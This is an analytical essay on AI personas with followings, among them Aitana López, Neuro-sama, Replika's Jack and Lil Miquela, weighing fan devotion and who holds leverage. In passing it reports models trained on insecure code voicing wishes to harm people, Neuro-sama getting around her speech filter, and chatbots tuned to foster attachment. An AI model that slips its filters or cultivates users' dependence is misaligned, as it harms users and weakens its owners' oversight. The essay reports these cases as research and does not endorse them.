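# AI personas with followings: how durable the devotion is, and whether it gives power apart from the owner

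## What an AI persona is, and what it means to follow one

An AI persona is a named character with a consistent manner that addresses the public, or a single user, wholly or partly through an AI system. People follow some of these characters on Instagram, watch them on live streams, pay for their pictures or talk to them every evening. Virtual celebrities existed before the current technology. According to SMARTmania's *Nepotřebují spánek ani platit hotel*, the Brazilian retailer Magazine Luiza has had its virtual saleswoman Lu since 2003, and the computer-drawn Lil Miquela joined Instagram in 2016. Language models and image generators can now produce such a character's output without a writer or illustrator for each piece, and in many cases they also allow the character to reply.

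Aitana López is a typical recent example of an AI persona. Her Instagram profile is labelled as AI-generated and has 404,000 followers. On Fanvue, a subscription site similar to OnlyFans, fans pay €15 a month for lingerie pictures of her, and the account brings in more than €4,000 a month, according to Infobae's *Una influencer factura más de 4.000 euros al mes* (2026). The Clueless, a Barcelona agency with five employees, runs her. Its staff wanted a model with no travel or scheduling problems, and they gave her hobbies, a personality and a life story.

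Any fan who looks can see the label, so the payments don't simply come from deception. Would the same people keep paying if the agency changed her face, sold her to another firm or switched her off? If some would stay devoted to her whatever the agency did, does their devotion give anyone power that The Clueless does not control?

The answer probably differs by kind of persona. The two features that matter most are how much of the output a human writes or approves, and whether the character addresses one audience or each user separately. Among the names in the table, Neuro-sama is a streamer whose live speech comes from a language model, and Truth Terminal is an X account whose posts a language model drafts. Jack is the "husband" of Sara Megan Kay, who met him in the companion app Replika. GPT-4o is the OpenAI chatbot model whose fans campaigned to keep it.

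| Kind | Example | Human hand in the output | Whom it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted influencer | Aitana López | A team decides looks, opinions and story, and picks each post | One audience |
| AI streamer | Neuro-sama | People set up the character; a model produces the speech live | One audience, with replies to some viewers |
| Semi-autonomous account | Truth Terminal | A model drafts; a person may approve or block posts | One audience, with public replies |
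| Companion persona | Jack | A company builds the system and the user shapes the character; nobody approves each reply | Each user separately |
| Chatbot model with fans | GPT-4o | A developer trains the model; nobody approves each reply | Each user separately, though fans meet in public |

Some virtual figures with followings are not, strictly speaking, AI personas. Shudu, a virtual model with about 236,000 Instagram followers, was built by the photographer Cameron-James Wilson in an ordinary 3D program in 2017. A living model later provided her movements, and other women worked on her story and voice. VTubers, the animated streamers who became popular in East Asia after 2016, can also be mistaken for AI personas, but human performers voice them. Kizuna Ai, the first to become famous worldwide, played an artificial intelligence. In *Entertainers Between Real and Virtual*, Yin, Shen and Xiao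 (2025) interviewed 21 regular VTuber viewers and found that they formed relationships with a blend of performer and character. The performer supplied intimacy, relatability and authenticity, while the drawn character supplied escapism, novelty and a sense of continuity after the stream ended. If those viewers are typical, an AI streamer, which has a drawn character but no performer, lacks the main source of intimacy. However, 21 people with an average age of about 21 are a weak basis for a prediction.

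Scripted personas are also becoming more automated. Kelly Allison, who runs a communications agency, told Marie Claire UK (*Meet the AI Wellness Influencers Making Dubious Health Claims*, 2026) that many virtual influencers' profiles are "bot-managed" and can answer comments and follow people back. She gave no count, so this is one practitioner's impression.

In every row, it matters whether followers know what they are following. Jessica Foster, an AI-made persona, appeared in images as a blonde American soldier beside fighter jets and Donald Trump. She gained more than a million Instagram followers in four months, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Many of her admirers did not know she was AI-made, according to NDTV's *MAGA Fell In Love With A Blonde US Army Soldier*. Her follower count is therefore weak evidence of what people will feel for a character they know to be artificial.

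### How a persona is made

A persona that talks starts with a base model, a neural network that developers train to predict how a text continues, using a vast collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. Good prediction requires some grasp of who is speaking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to keep track of what Linda believes and what David wants. By training on millions of documents, it becomes able to simulate many people, fictional characters and fictional machines.

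In the next stage, post-training, the developer feeds the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjusts its parameters to make the Assistant's turns more helpful, accurate and thoughtful. According to the persona selection model, this stage keeps the existing cast of characters but selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. On this view, a person who chats with Claude or ChatGPT is dealing mainly with a character, much as a reader of a novel deals with its hero and only indirectly with its author.

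To build an AI girlfriend or streamer, a company adds more layers. Character instructions, which the model receives before the conversation starts, set out a name, a past and a way of talking. Extra training on sample dialogue can make the character's manner more stable. Memory is usually a store of notes from earlier conversations, which the software gives the model again when they seem relevant. A synthetic voice and an avatar complete the character. The Autonomy Institute's *Me Myself and AI* (2025) attributes a companion's emotional presence to its avatar, customisable personality and long-term memory.

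Some of the evidence that Marks and colleagues collect concerns how stable such a character is. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin answers in German, with no examples of it doing so. When they then told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, so a description alone was enough to establish a trait. In another experiment, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models began to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. On the persona account, the training had changed the model's picture of the Assistant's character. Fans who complain after a technical update that "the personality is different" may therefore be right, even if the developer meant to change something narrow. Researchers also found that emotional conversations could move a model away from its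 usual Assistant character. Companion users have such conversations, so the default character may be least stable for the people most attached to it.

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that it is unsettled how far their account applies. The model may be neutral, with any agency belonging to the character it runs, or it may have aims of its own and use the character as a mask. They also concede that current tools may detect what a model kept from its initial training more easily than what it learned later, which would bias the evidence in their favour.

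Even on a modest version of the model, the character and the network that produces its words are different things, and different parties can hold the network, the instructions, the memories and the face. A persona's portability is the extent to which somebody can rebuild it on another model or service and have its followers accept it as the same one. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* reports that Kay now uses AI tools besides Replika to talk with Jack and to make pictures of him. She accepts the Jack on those tools as the same one.

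### When the figure answers back

A fan's bond with a distant celebrity is usually called a parasocial relationship, a term from Donald Horton and Richard Wohl, who wrote about radio, film and television in 1956. Reagle's *Parasocial relationships, 'stans', and 'try guys'* quotes their definition of it as a "seeming face-to-face relationship between spectator and performer". They called the intimacy an illusion because the relationship was "inevitably one-sided". Schramm's *Parasocial Interactions and Relationships* explains that the viewer's response could not reach the performer. Later researchers separate parasocial interaction, which happens during the programme, from a parasocial relationship, which lasts between programmes and is therefore the one that matters for durability.

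Horton and Wohl wrote that most people form such bonds alongside an ordinary social life, and did not consider this an illness. They made exceptions for fans whose bond replaces every other relationship and for fans who wrongly believe the star returns their attachment.

A companion persona does not fit this scheme, because it answers the user. According to *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), an AI agent differs from a television personality mainly in that it can "talk back", which makes people more inclined to respond to it socially. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of role-play on Character.AI, calls the effect an illusion of reciprocity and suggests that it may bind people more strongly than one-way fandom. Some participants had missed real-life engagements to spend longer on the site. A scoping review by Liu, summarised in *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), warns that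 modern chatbots are more responsive than anything Horton and Wohl had in mind, and that researchers who borrow their term are tempted to treat the exchange as more mutual than it is.

Liu's caution seems right, but Jack really does reply to what Kay writes, whether or not anything on the other side cares. She therefore has a history with Jack that no other person shares. Aitana López's subscribers all receive the same pictures, so "parasocial" describes them well. If the service changes, Kay has a stronger reason to object than a subscriber would, because she loses something fitted to her. But she also has fewer natural allies, since nobody else has lost quite the same thing.

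The distinction between a companion and an ordinary assistant is also weak. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) studied heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika through a survey of 202 people and 30 interviews, and found that the two uses overlapped. Many of these users relied on a chatbot for company while denying that it had real human qualities, a view Kay puts more bluntly as "We're lonely, not stupid."

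### Followers, subscribers, attachment and action

An AI persona's following can be measured by how many people follow it, how many pay, how many feel attached to it, and how many would do something for its sake. These numbers can differ, though writers on this subject often treat the follower count as a measure of devotion.

Lu has 9.7 million followers, and the most popular of her recent Instagram posts had 609 likes when Infobae looked, or about one for every 16,000 followers. A recent video by the podcaster Alex Cooper, who is human and has 7.9 million followers, had 137,000 likes, about one for every 58. But another virtual character, the singer Milla Sofia, drew 89,200 likes on one post with only 686,000 followers, about one for every 8. Single posts are a crude sample, but the rates vary so widely that a follower count alone is almost useless as a measure of attention.

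Even fewer followers pay. At €15 each, €4,000 a month corresponds to roughly 270 full-price subscriptions, compared with more than 4,000 followers on Fanvue and 404,000 on Instagram. The true number of payers would be higher if the €4,000 is what remains after the platform's cut, and lower if it includes extra sales. Either way, about one Instagram follower in 1,500 seems to pay.

Survey estimates of attachment to AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. Axios reports a US-UK survey by the independent researcher Walter Pasquarelli in which nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 had some experience of AI chatbots for companionship, which could mean a single use. Under 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond or attachment to an AI system, and no other age group had a higher share. Axios gives no sample size. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional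 support* (2026) covers a narrower question, put to Americans in February 2026. Among those aged 18 to 29, 7% used chatbots for companionship and 20% for emotional support or advice.

Other American polls also produce results near the low figure when the question is about feeling. Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot* reports that 6.4% of 1,000 adults polled in November 2025 said they had ever felt an emotional or romantic connection with one. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) counts 27% of internet-using adults as companion users, but its definition includes people who chat for amusement or ask for personal advice. Only 31% of these companion users call their chatbot a friend, which is about 8% of internet-using adults. The survey results are therefore closer than the headline figures suggest. Contact is common among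 the young, but only somewhere between one adult in twenty and one in ten is attached to a chatbot. In the United States, that is still many millions of people.

Willingness to act is much harder to poll. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) has the closest of these figures: 11% of companion users had used their bot to help explore who or what to vote for. Asking a chatbot about an election shows much less commitment than voting as it suggests, and less still than campaigning for it. Only what people pay, sign, boycott or abandon at some personal sacrifice can show whether they are willing to act.

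### Who holds the leverage

Such conduct gives somebody leverage, meaning the ability to make others act differently because followers will pay, vote, protest or leave. This leverage can lie in three places.

The power that comes from a persona's following may belong to its owner. An owner is whoever can change, move or switch off the persona, and often several parties share that control. The Clueless decides what Aitana López wears and which brands she promotes, while Instagram and Fanvue can each remove her account. Jessica Foster also had an operator. Indicator's *The Instagram AI influencer grift is evolving* reports that, according to OnlyFans, an ID-verified creator held her account there. When fans buy what a persona's owner advertises, the owner has the ordinary power of a brand.

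Followers may instead hold power over the owner. If enough subscribers threaten to cancel, a company may restore a character it meant to drop. They rally around the persona, but the pressure on the company comes from them as paying customers. Kay is hard to classify because she is Jack's devoted follower and also one of his owners, since she can carry him to other tools.

The remaining possibility is that the persona holds the leverage, or that nobody does. For the persona to fully hold it, the character or the model behind it would need aims that its followers' actions serve. The persona selection model leaves open whether the character or the model would have those aims. Nobody holds the leverage, and no such aims are needed, if a model writes something that no person approved and followers act on it, producing a result that no human chose.

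Owner-independent leverage is leverage that the owner does not direct and cannot easily end. A subscribers' revolt can qualify, but in that case the followers are in charge and the owner can negotiate with them. Showing power that no person directs would require a case in which followers acted on output that nobody had written or approved, and kept doing so after the owner tried to stop them.

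## The view that AI personas win real devotion

A persona's following gives nobody much leverage unless the followers care about the character. There is a good case that many of them do, and that their devotion is ordinary fandom. People have always loved figures who don't know them, including some who never existed. Readers mourn characters in novels, and the VTuber viewers whom Yin and colleagues interviewed got escapism and a sense of continuity from a drawn character. On this view, an AI persona is one more such figure. Because a character without a performer has no life off screen, devotion to it may even be steadier than devotion to a human star, who can retire, fall ill or disgrace herself.

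The AI streamer Neuro-sama briefly had more subscribers than any human on the live-streaming site Twitch. This is the best evidence against the view of Twitch's chief executive, Dan Clancy, who thinks AI personas don't win real devotion. "People come to live streaming for that human connection," he says in The National's *As AI reshapes entertainment, can it ever replace human connection?* (2026), and he believes audiences can tell a person from a digital substitute.

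### Neuro-sama and her maker

A programmer known as Vedal wrote the first version of Neuro-sama in 2018, as a bot that played the rhythm game osu!. He relaunched her in December 2022 as a VTuber, with an anime girl's body, a synthetic voice and a language model to write what she says. She chats with viewers, sings, plays games and reacts to videos. He has since added a second character, Evil Neuro, whom fans treat as her sister. According to Tubefilter's *It's happening*, Vedal built the system independently rather than simply adding an avatar to ChatGPT.

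Vedal also appears in the show, as a cartoon turtle, and many of the jokes are at his expense. A fan quoted by Tubefilter describes his job as making Neuro-sama "better at trolling him nonstop". He had to remove a metal-pipe sound effect because the characters played it constantly, and after one memory upgrade they called him a mosquito for weeks. In some streams, viewers watch him develop the software and argue with Neuro-sama about whether her emotions are real. Nobody writes her lines, but Vedal acts as her straight man and decides what she can do. The Daily Dot's *An AI-powered VTuber has become the top Twitch streamer* quotes a 2023 Bloomberg interview in which he attributed her popularity partly to novelty and partly to her saying things that "humans wouldn't really say".

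### What her fans feel

*My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest account of her audience. The researchers surveyed 334 fans, interviewed 12, and analysed the chat and paid messages from eight of her streams. They compared these with 14 streams by two human VTubers, Filian and Camila, whose style and audience size were similar.

Almost all the fans (96%) first found her through a video platform's recommendations, while friends played a part for 17% and forums for 7%. When Ye and colleagues asked what had attracted them, 92% rated the fun of watching the community interact with an AI as important, and 90% said the same of the unpredictable atmosphere. Interviewees remembered her turning viewers' risqué jokes back on them, getting around her own speech filter and controlling a robot body.

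People stayed for somewhat different reasons. Asked an open question about what had made them regular viewers, 19% mentioned special events, another 19% mentioned conversations about what an AI is and whether it has feelings, and 15% mentioned the idea of Neuro-sama as an "electronic daughter". The best example of a special event is Evil Neuro's birthday stream, where many viewers thought that Evil had been treated worse than her sister. One fan found the controversy shocking and said, "from then on I became a firm member of the swarm", using the fans' name for themselves. The quarrel is also relevant to leverage, because viewers who felt sorry for Evil were presumably annoyed with Vedal, the only one who could have given her a better party.

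Ye and colleagues measured attachment with a 12-item scale of parasocial interaction, with four statements each about feeling, thinking and acting. Fans rated their agreement from 1 to 5. The table shows, for nine of the statements, the share of fans who agreed with each.

| Part of the scale | Statement, in short | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling | I like her as a streamer | 99% |
| Feeling | Her streams relax and comfort me | 98% |
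| Feeling | I am happy when she wins praise | 94% |
| Feeling | I feel sad or sympathetic when she runs into trouble | Over half |
| Thinking | She has a coherent, unique personality | 83% |
| Thinking | I pay close attention to how she behaves | 76% |
| Thinking | I often think about why she says things | 56% |
| Acting | I wonder what she would say about a topic | 79% |
| Acting | I often want to ask her something or give my opinion | 69% |

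Some of these results were almost inevitable given who was surveyed, so we learn very little from the finding that 99% of respondents like Neuro-sama. Ye and colleagues recruited mainly in Neuro-sama fan groups on Discord and the Chinese service QQ, but also on public social media and among their own contacts. They offered three Neuro-sama plush toys as prizes because only fans would want one. More than half of the respondents watched her almost every day, and 77% watched at least three times a week.

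The respondents also differ from her wider audience in how many of them pay. Some 42% had paid for something connected with her, whereas only 1.59% of the people who chatted in the sampled streams bought a highlighted message. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers any payment at any time and the second covers one kind of payment over about 20 hours. Still, the gap is so wide that the survey has to be read as describing devotees. It can show what devotion to an AI streamer is like, but not how common it is among people who watch one.

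The study's portrait of the devotees is quite convincing. They knew they were watching an AI, and 72% described her as a technical project by excellent developers. But 70% also chose "virtual friend" and 69% "electronic daughter", while only 45% saw her as a program to test and explore. In the interviews, some fans said they responded to her as they would to a real person, and one compared her own affection to liking anime, comics and games. A human fandom can include both attitudes. The study can't show that the bond is as strong as the one with a human VTuber, because Ye and colleagues did not give the same scale to fans of Filian or Camila.

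Clancy's objection also looks weaker when we consider the other viewers. He told The National that community has made live streaming grow, and Neuro-sama's fans have one. When Ye and colleagues asked for the community's most important meme, 34% named the Swarm. Viewers may well come for human connection and find it in the chat, through their shared interest in an AI. They would then be loyal to one another as well as to her, and some of the attachment could outlast changes to the character.

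### Consistency in place of a performer

Japanese fans call the human behind a VTuber the *nakanohito*, the person inside. For viewers of human VTubers, authenticity depends on a delicate match between that person and the character. Ye and colleagues argue that Neuro-sama's fans know nobody is inside and regard her as authentic because she keeps to her personality. One interviewee called her a complete role-play that "never breaks character". Others thought it important that there was no performer who could suddenly vanish or whose identity strangers could expose. Ye and colleagues call this a transparent parasocial relationship because the fans' affection doesn't rest on an illusion about what she is.

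This idea would explain how 83% of fans can see a coherent personality in Neuro-sama even though more than 90% consider her less predictable than human VTubers. Her next line may surprise them and still sound like her. She can also change over time without losing them. One long-time viewer listed upgrades to her intelligence, personality and voice as signs of growth, while another said that "the core Neuro-sama is still there, inside her". Such fans might accept a lot of change, as long as it looked like development.

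The evidence that a coherent personality makes Neuro-sama authentic to fans is thinner than the evidence that they are fond of her. The survey asked whether her personality was coherent but not whether that made her authentic, so the link rests on twelve interviews, and some interviewees said the absence of a performer was unimportant to them. Ye and colleagues describe her as fully autonomous, yet when they advertised for interviewees who also followed human VTubers, they added "excluding Vedal", which suggests that they expected fans to count him as one. Viewers in Yin and colleagues' study relied on the performer for intimacy, and Vedal, who appears with Neuro-sama, bickers with her and looks after her, may supply part of it for her fans.

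A language model's manner can drift, as Marks and colleagues' examples show, so a persona doesn't stay consistent merely because it has no human performer. If Neuro-sama has stayed recognisable through several years of upgrades, it is because Vedal took care to keep her so. Fans who trust her never to disappear are trusting him, even if they don't think of it that way.

### Why they pay

When Ye and colleagues asked the paying fans for their main reasons, 81% chose affection for Neuro-sama and 77% chose support for Vedal and his work. These shares add up to 158%, so at least 58% of the payers must have chosen both. Most of them, then, felt both devotion to the persona and goodwill towards its owner. Only a conflict between Neuro-sama and Vedal would show which feeling was stronger.

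Another motive, visible in the logs, is the chance to start something new on the stream. Viewers on Twitch can pay to have a message highlighted, and Ye and colleagues had an AI model sort these messages into reactive ones, which comment on what has just happened, and proactive ones, which try to start something new. A researcher checked 50 of the model's decisions and agreed with all of them. For Neuro-sama, 85% of the paid messages were proactive, while for the human VTubers more than half were reactive. Once, when Neuro-sama was musing about her memory, a viewer paid to ask, "What do you remember about me?" Neuro-sama then began asking viewers for their birthdays and "remembering" them, which became a new segment of the stream. In Neuro-sama's free chat, questions and commands were the largest category, at 26%, while simple reactions dominated in the human streams.

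Ye and colleagues conclude that fans are paying to take part in the performance. A paid message to a human streamer is mostly a way to applaud or be noticed, but a paid message to the AI streamer directly affects what the model says next. The finding supports the view that these fans are deeply involved. The messages also give them a small amount of minute-by-minute control over the persona, which fans of a scripted influencer like Aitana López don't have. But Vedal designed the system that reads out their messages, and he can change it.

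They also report that her income from paid messages varied less from stream to stream than the two humans' did, and take this as a sign of a resilient fan economy. On its own, this is weak evidence of resilience, because they deliberately left out streams with special events, and 68% of paying fans said they paid mainly on special occasions.

### How many stay after the party

Those occasions can raise her subscriber numbers. A Twitch subscription costs about $5 a month, and viewers can buy one for themselves or for someone else. When many people buy at once, they set off a Hype Train, a meter that climbs through numbered levels until the buying slows. Streamers therefore hold marathon broadcasts, or subathons, to keep people buying.

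On 1 January 2025, Neuro-sama's channel, vedal987, set a Hype Train record at level 111. Streams Charts, a firm that tracks streaming audiences, puts the channel's peak that month at 167,017 subscriptions. (Tubefilter gives nearly 85,000 for the record stream, which probably covers only the subscriptions that viewers bought during the Hype Train.) About a year later, before the next marathon, the channel had about 7,500 subscriptions, according to Spilled.gg's *Vedal987 hits 162,000 active Twitch subscriptions and becomes the platform’s most-subscribed channel*. If that figure is right, the channel had lost more than 95% of its peak subscriptions.

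The audience then returned. *An AI-powered VTuber is now the most popular Twitch streamer* (Patterson, 2026) reported that by 2 January 2026 the channel had an estimated 162,459 active subscribers, while the runner-up, the human streamer Jynxzi, had 73,942. About 158,000 of the channel's subscriptions were gifts, by Spilled.gg's count. The Hype Train reached level 126, another record. The subscriber total kept rising, to 296,482 a few days later according to the Daily Dot, and to 304,048 on 7 January according to *AI VTuber Vedal987 Reportedly Earns $400,000 a Month on Twitch* (Gatollari, 2026). An undated article, *Evil Neuro just pushed an AI VTuber channel into Twitch’s top 3*, reports more than 328,900 during a marathon that Evil Neuro led.

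A gifted subscription is weak evidence that the person who receives it cares. Gatollari quotes a Reddit user who had been given one and didn't follow the channel. Gatollari also notes that Jynxzi's average audience was more than three times Neuro-sama's. The gifts do show that the buyers were enthusiastic, but one person can buy many of them.

Horetski (2026) reported in *Jynxzi dethrones Vedal987’s AI VTuber Neuro-sama as most-subscribed Twitch streamer* that Jynxzi was back in first place by 26 January, with 81,676 subscribers. On 6 February, Streams Charts (2026) ranked vedal987 fourth with 32,343 paid subscriptions, roughly a tenth of the channel's total a month before. The two counts come from different trackers and may not measure quite the same thing, but a difference in method is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

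This probably doesn't mean that affection for an AI fades quickly, because subscription peaks on Twitch reflect special events, and human streamers' numbers also fall afterwards. On Streams Charts' list, six channels have had higher all-time peaks than vedal987's 167,017, all of them run by people. Kai Cenat's was the highest, at 728,535 in November 2024. Only one of the six, Jynxzi's, was among the twenty most-subscribed channels in February 2026, when 15,551 subscriptions were enough for twentieth place.

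In February 2026, after the marathon, the channel had 32,343 subscribers, over four times the 7,500 or so it had before. The core of committed subscribers may have grown, or some gift subscriptions from the second week of January may not have run out yet. The channel was still active in mid-November 2026, when The Daily Superchat's *Neuro-sama Plays Uno With Amalee, Geega and Matarakan* described her trading barbs with three guests, but its subscriber count by then is unclear. The best evidence of staying power is that, a year after the first record, enough people turned up to break it.

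### Attachment by design

Neuro-sama's fans chose her, so their devotion may come more from who they are than from anything Vedal built. An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning people to a chatbot at random. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, with 2,028 British adults chosen to match the census. Each talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

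All the participants used the same model, Llama-3.1-70B, but the researchers varied how much relationship-seeking behaviour it showed, such as joking, claiming feelings, confiding in users and showing an interest in them. They identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with this behaviour, called a steering vector, and added or subtracted it to produce five versions, from cold and formal to extremely warm. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and to use a chatbot with or without a memory of earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions a month later.

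The warm versions produced more attachment than the cold ones. On scales from 0 to 100, people who had a warm version were 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended and felt 10.3 points better understood. They relied on the chatbot slightly more (2.7 points) and were slightly more comfortable telling it personal things (2.5 points). Their desire for future AI companionship was 5.8 points higher, but a single conversation had no detectable effect on that desire a month later. A moderately warm version had the strongest effects, while the warmest one put people off. The National describes a 2026 study in which highly realistic AI streamers can also provoke negative reactions.

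The warm versions' lead over the cold ones for being engaging, however, fell from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 by the twentieth, because people had tired of the warm chatbots and grown to like the cold ones. Over the month, participants felt less understood but sadder at parting. The sadness rose mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of wanting from liking, which can also happen in addiction. Only 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, though, and 45% came to both want it and like it more. A warm chatbot led to about one extra case of wanting more while liking less for every 23 people.

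A month with a warm chatbot made no measurable difference to people's emotional health, loneliness or social connections. The chatbot's memory had little effect on attachment, although participants clearly noticed it. This is surprising given how much the makers of companion apps rely on memory. Four weeks may be too short for a shared history to matter. Jack's memories matter to Sara Megan Kay, but she has known him much longer.

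This trial fills the largest gap in the fan study's evidence that AI personas win real devotion. Its participants were ordinary adults with no fan community around them, and a deliberate change in the chatbot's manner still made them more attached. But a gain of six points out of a hundred is far short of devotion, and the one test of behaviour gave a mixed result. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were twice those in the single-conversation group, although people were not assigned to the two groups at random. Averaged over the versions, warm chatbots got no more goodbyes than cold ones, partly because the coldest version got a surprising number.

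*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports on another four-week trial, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers varied whether the chatbot used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. Neither change had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four measures, and those who trusted it and felt drawn to it were more dependent on it. These are correlations, and people who are already lonely may well talk to a chatbot more.

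The two trials conflict on one point. Personal conversations increased reliance by 8.6 points in Kirk and colleagues' trial but had no significant effect on dependence in the other, which was half the size and split its participants among nine combinations of voice and topic. The other results are compatible because the trials changed different things. The engaging voice changed how the chatbot sounded, while the steering vector changed what it said about itself and how much interest it showed in the user. An owner who wants users to become attached probably has to change what the chatbot says and how much interest it shows. Some developers may already be doing this, perhaps unintentionally. Kirk and colleagues had a model score 100 leading chatbot models from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was not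 far below the level that produced the most attachment.

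## The view that the audience comes for the novelty and leaves

The people in Kirk and colleagues' trial lost some of their enthusiasm for warm chatbots within a month, and a sceptic would expect the same of audiences for AI characters in general. People try a rock band with no human members, or a sitcom that software writes around the clock, because it is novel. Once the novelty wears off, the act has to compete with human performers, whom most people prefer. A few AI characters, such as Neuro-sama, have kept an audience, but any large number of attempts will produce a few that last.

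Judging AI music by its ten biggest acts means looking only at the winners among a large number of attempts. Kapwing, which sells AI-powered editing software, estimated that those ten acts had earned $6.1 million on Spotify and YouTube, according to Paste's *10 biggest AI music artists have made $6.1 million* (2026). Spotify removed 75 million AI-generated tracks in the year to September 2025, according to VICE's *Spotify’s New Verify Badge Will Call Out AI-Generated Slop* (2026). Much of that was probably spam whose makers never hoped for fans, so it would be unfair to count each track as a failed artist.

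### Trust in virtual and human influencers

Research on virtual influencers gives some support to the claim that people prefer humans. Sakuma and colleagues, as summarised by Yin and colleagues, compared people's willingness to buy products promoted by human and virtual influencers. The humans were more persuasive overall, but the virtual influencers could do better in particular domains.

*Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on trust in humanlike machines, describes interviews by Lou and colleagues with people who follow virtual influencers. Almost all of them said they trusted these characters less. Their parasocial relationships with the characters were weak, and the characters made them aware of brands without making them want to buy. Since these people had chosen to follow virtual influencers, their responses are stronger evidence against the characters' appeal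 than the same responses from strangers would be. However, the interviews covered only a few well-known characters.

The size of the gap probably depends on what the character is selling. *Persuasive differences between human and virtual influencers in health supplement advertising* gives the example of Rozy, a South Korean virtual influencer who promotes health supplements. Rozy has no body and has never taken a supplement, so consumers have good reason to doubt her recommendation. They have less reason to doubt her about a dress, because they can see how it looks on her.

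Other comparisons are more favorable to virtual influencers. *Characteristics of Human-Like Virtual Profiles in Relation to Audience Reach and Engagement* describes mixed results in earlier research, with people finding virtual influencers less authentic and trustworthy in some settings but engaging with them about as much as with humans in others. In *When parasocial relationships meet food technology neophobia*, people with stronger parasocial relationships with a virtual influencer were more willing to buy the upcycled food she recommended. This is a correlation, and the study had no human influencer for comparison.

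Trust and willingness to buy are in any case poor measures of staying power. Someone may distrust a character's advice about vitamins but enjoy her pictures for years, or be charmed by her at first and forget her within days. Novelty and curiosity are also possible reasons why people engage with virtual influencers, according to the research on Instagram profiles. If so, an experiment that shows each participant a virtual influencer once will overstate how appealing she would be after six months. To find out whether audiences leave, we have to look at the same character at several dates.

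### Lil Miquela after ten years

Lil Miquela has been on Instagram since 2016, long enough for any novelty to fade. She had 2.6 million followers in April 2024, according to WBUR (2024). The following year she had nearly 2.5 million, having lost 141,837 in twelve months, according to data from the firm CreatorDB in Digiday's *Virtual influencers click with young audiences, yet brands’ interest wanes* (2025). Infobae's *Cuáles son las 10 de creadoras de contenido hechas con IA* (2026) put her at 2.2 million in October 2026, about 15% fewer than in April 2024.

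Some of the followers Miquela lost later may have been bots, because Instagram cleared out inactive accounts in May 2026. Financial Express' *Taylor Swift, Beyonce and Virat Kohli lose millions of followers* (2026) reports that Cristiano Ronaldo lost 8 million of his 673 million followers and Taylor Swift lost 4 million of about 279 million. They each lost between 1% and 1.5%, whereas Miquela lost roughly 12% between the last two counts. Unless she had an unusual number of bot followers, most of that drop has another cause.

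A 15% loss is modest for a ten-year-old act, and taken alone it counts against the novelty view. But ignoring an account is easier than unfollowing it, so follower counts fall more slowly than interest. Many followers of Miquela and of Naina, an Indian AI persona with 343,000 followers, seem to have lost interest without unfollowing. One of Miquela's recent photos had 1,048 likes, or about one for every 2,100 followers, compared with one for every 58 on the podcaster Alex Cooper's video. Miquela's account hides the like counts on many other posts, so the photo may not be typical, but CreatorDB also placed her in the 14th percentile for engagement on Instagram. Naina mostly gets fewer than 80 likes a post.

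Miquela's sponsors have been more loyal than that engagement would suggest. Audrezet, Koles and colleagues (2025) list Calvin Klein, Samsung and BMW among the companies she has worked with, and Sprout Social describes a sponsored video for the drink brand Liquid I.V. SUCCESS's *How AI Influencers Generate Millions Per Year* (2026) says she has reportedly earned an average of $2 million a year since 2016, but an average over a decade can't show whether her income is rising or falling. Other estimates of this kind are even weaker. SUCCESS also cites one, based on follower count, that Magazine Luiza's Lu generated $2.5 million from 74 sponsored posts in a year. That would be about $34,000 per post, although Lu gets very few likes for her number of followers.

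The evidence of a passing fashion is stronger among advertisers. Collabstr, a marketplace that connects brands with influencers, found that 86% of brands would accept AI creators in their campaigns in October 2024. Less than a year later, only 60% would. The World Federation of Advertisers surveyed 33 advertising executives in April 2025, and 60% had no plans to use virtual influencers, while 15% had tried them. Digiday's *Why virtual influencers have died off despite the AI boom* reports that brands had already lost interest once before, when excitement about the metaverse faded. Kyle Dulay, Collabstr's co-founder, considers this a normal cycle of boom and bust and expects the field to grow eventually.

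Young consumers seem less wary than the companies that want to reach them. The marketing platform Whop polled 2,001 Generation Z Americans in May 2025, and 40% said they followed a virtual influencer. A third said an AI influencer had affected something they bought. If the respondents understood the question and answered accurately, virtual influencers are more than a curiosity. But following an account takes almost no effort, and the poll doesn't show how long these followers will stay.

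### "Nothing, Forever"

In December 2022 a small company called Mismatch Media began streaming *Nothing, Forever*, an endless parody of the sitcom *Seinfeld*, on Twitch. A language model wrote the dialogue, and crude pixelated figures acted it out. By early February 2023 about 10,000 people were watching at a time, according to The Decoder's *24/7 AI Seinfeld show is back on Twitch* (2023). Then the main character, Larry Feinberg, made transphobic remarks in a stand-up routine, and Twitch suspended the show. After a technical fault, the makers had switched to an older model, wrongly believing that OpenAI's moderation system was checking its output.

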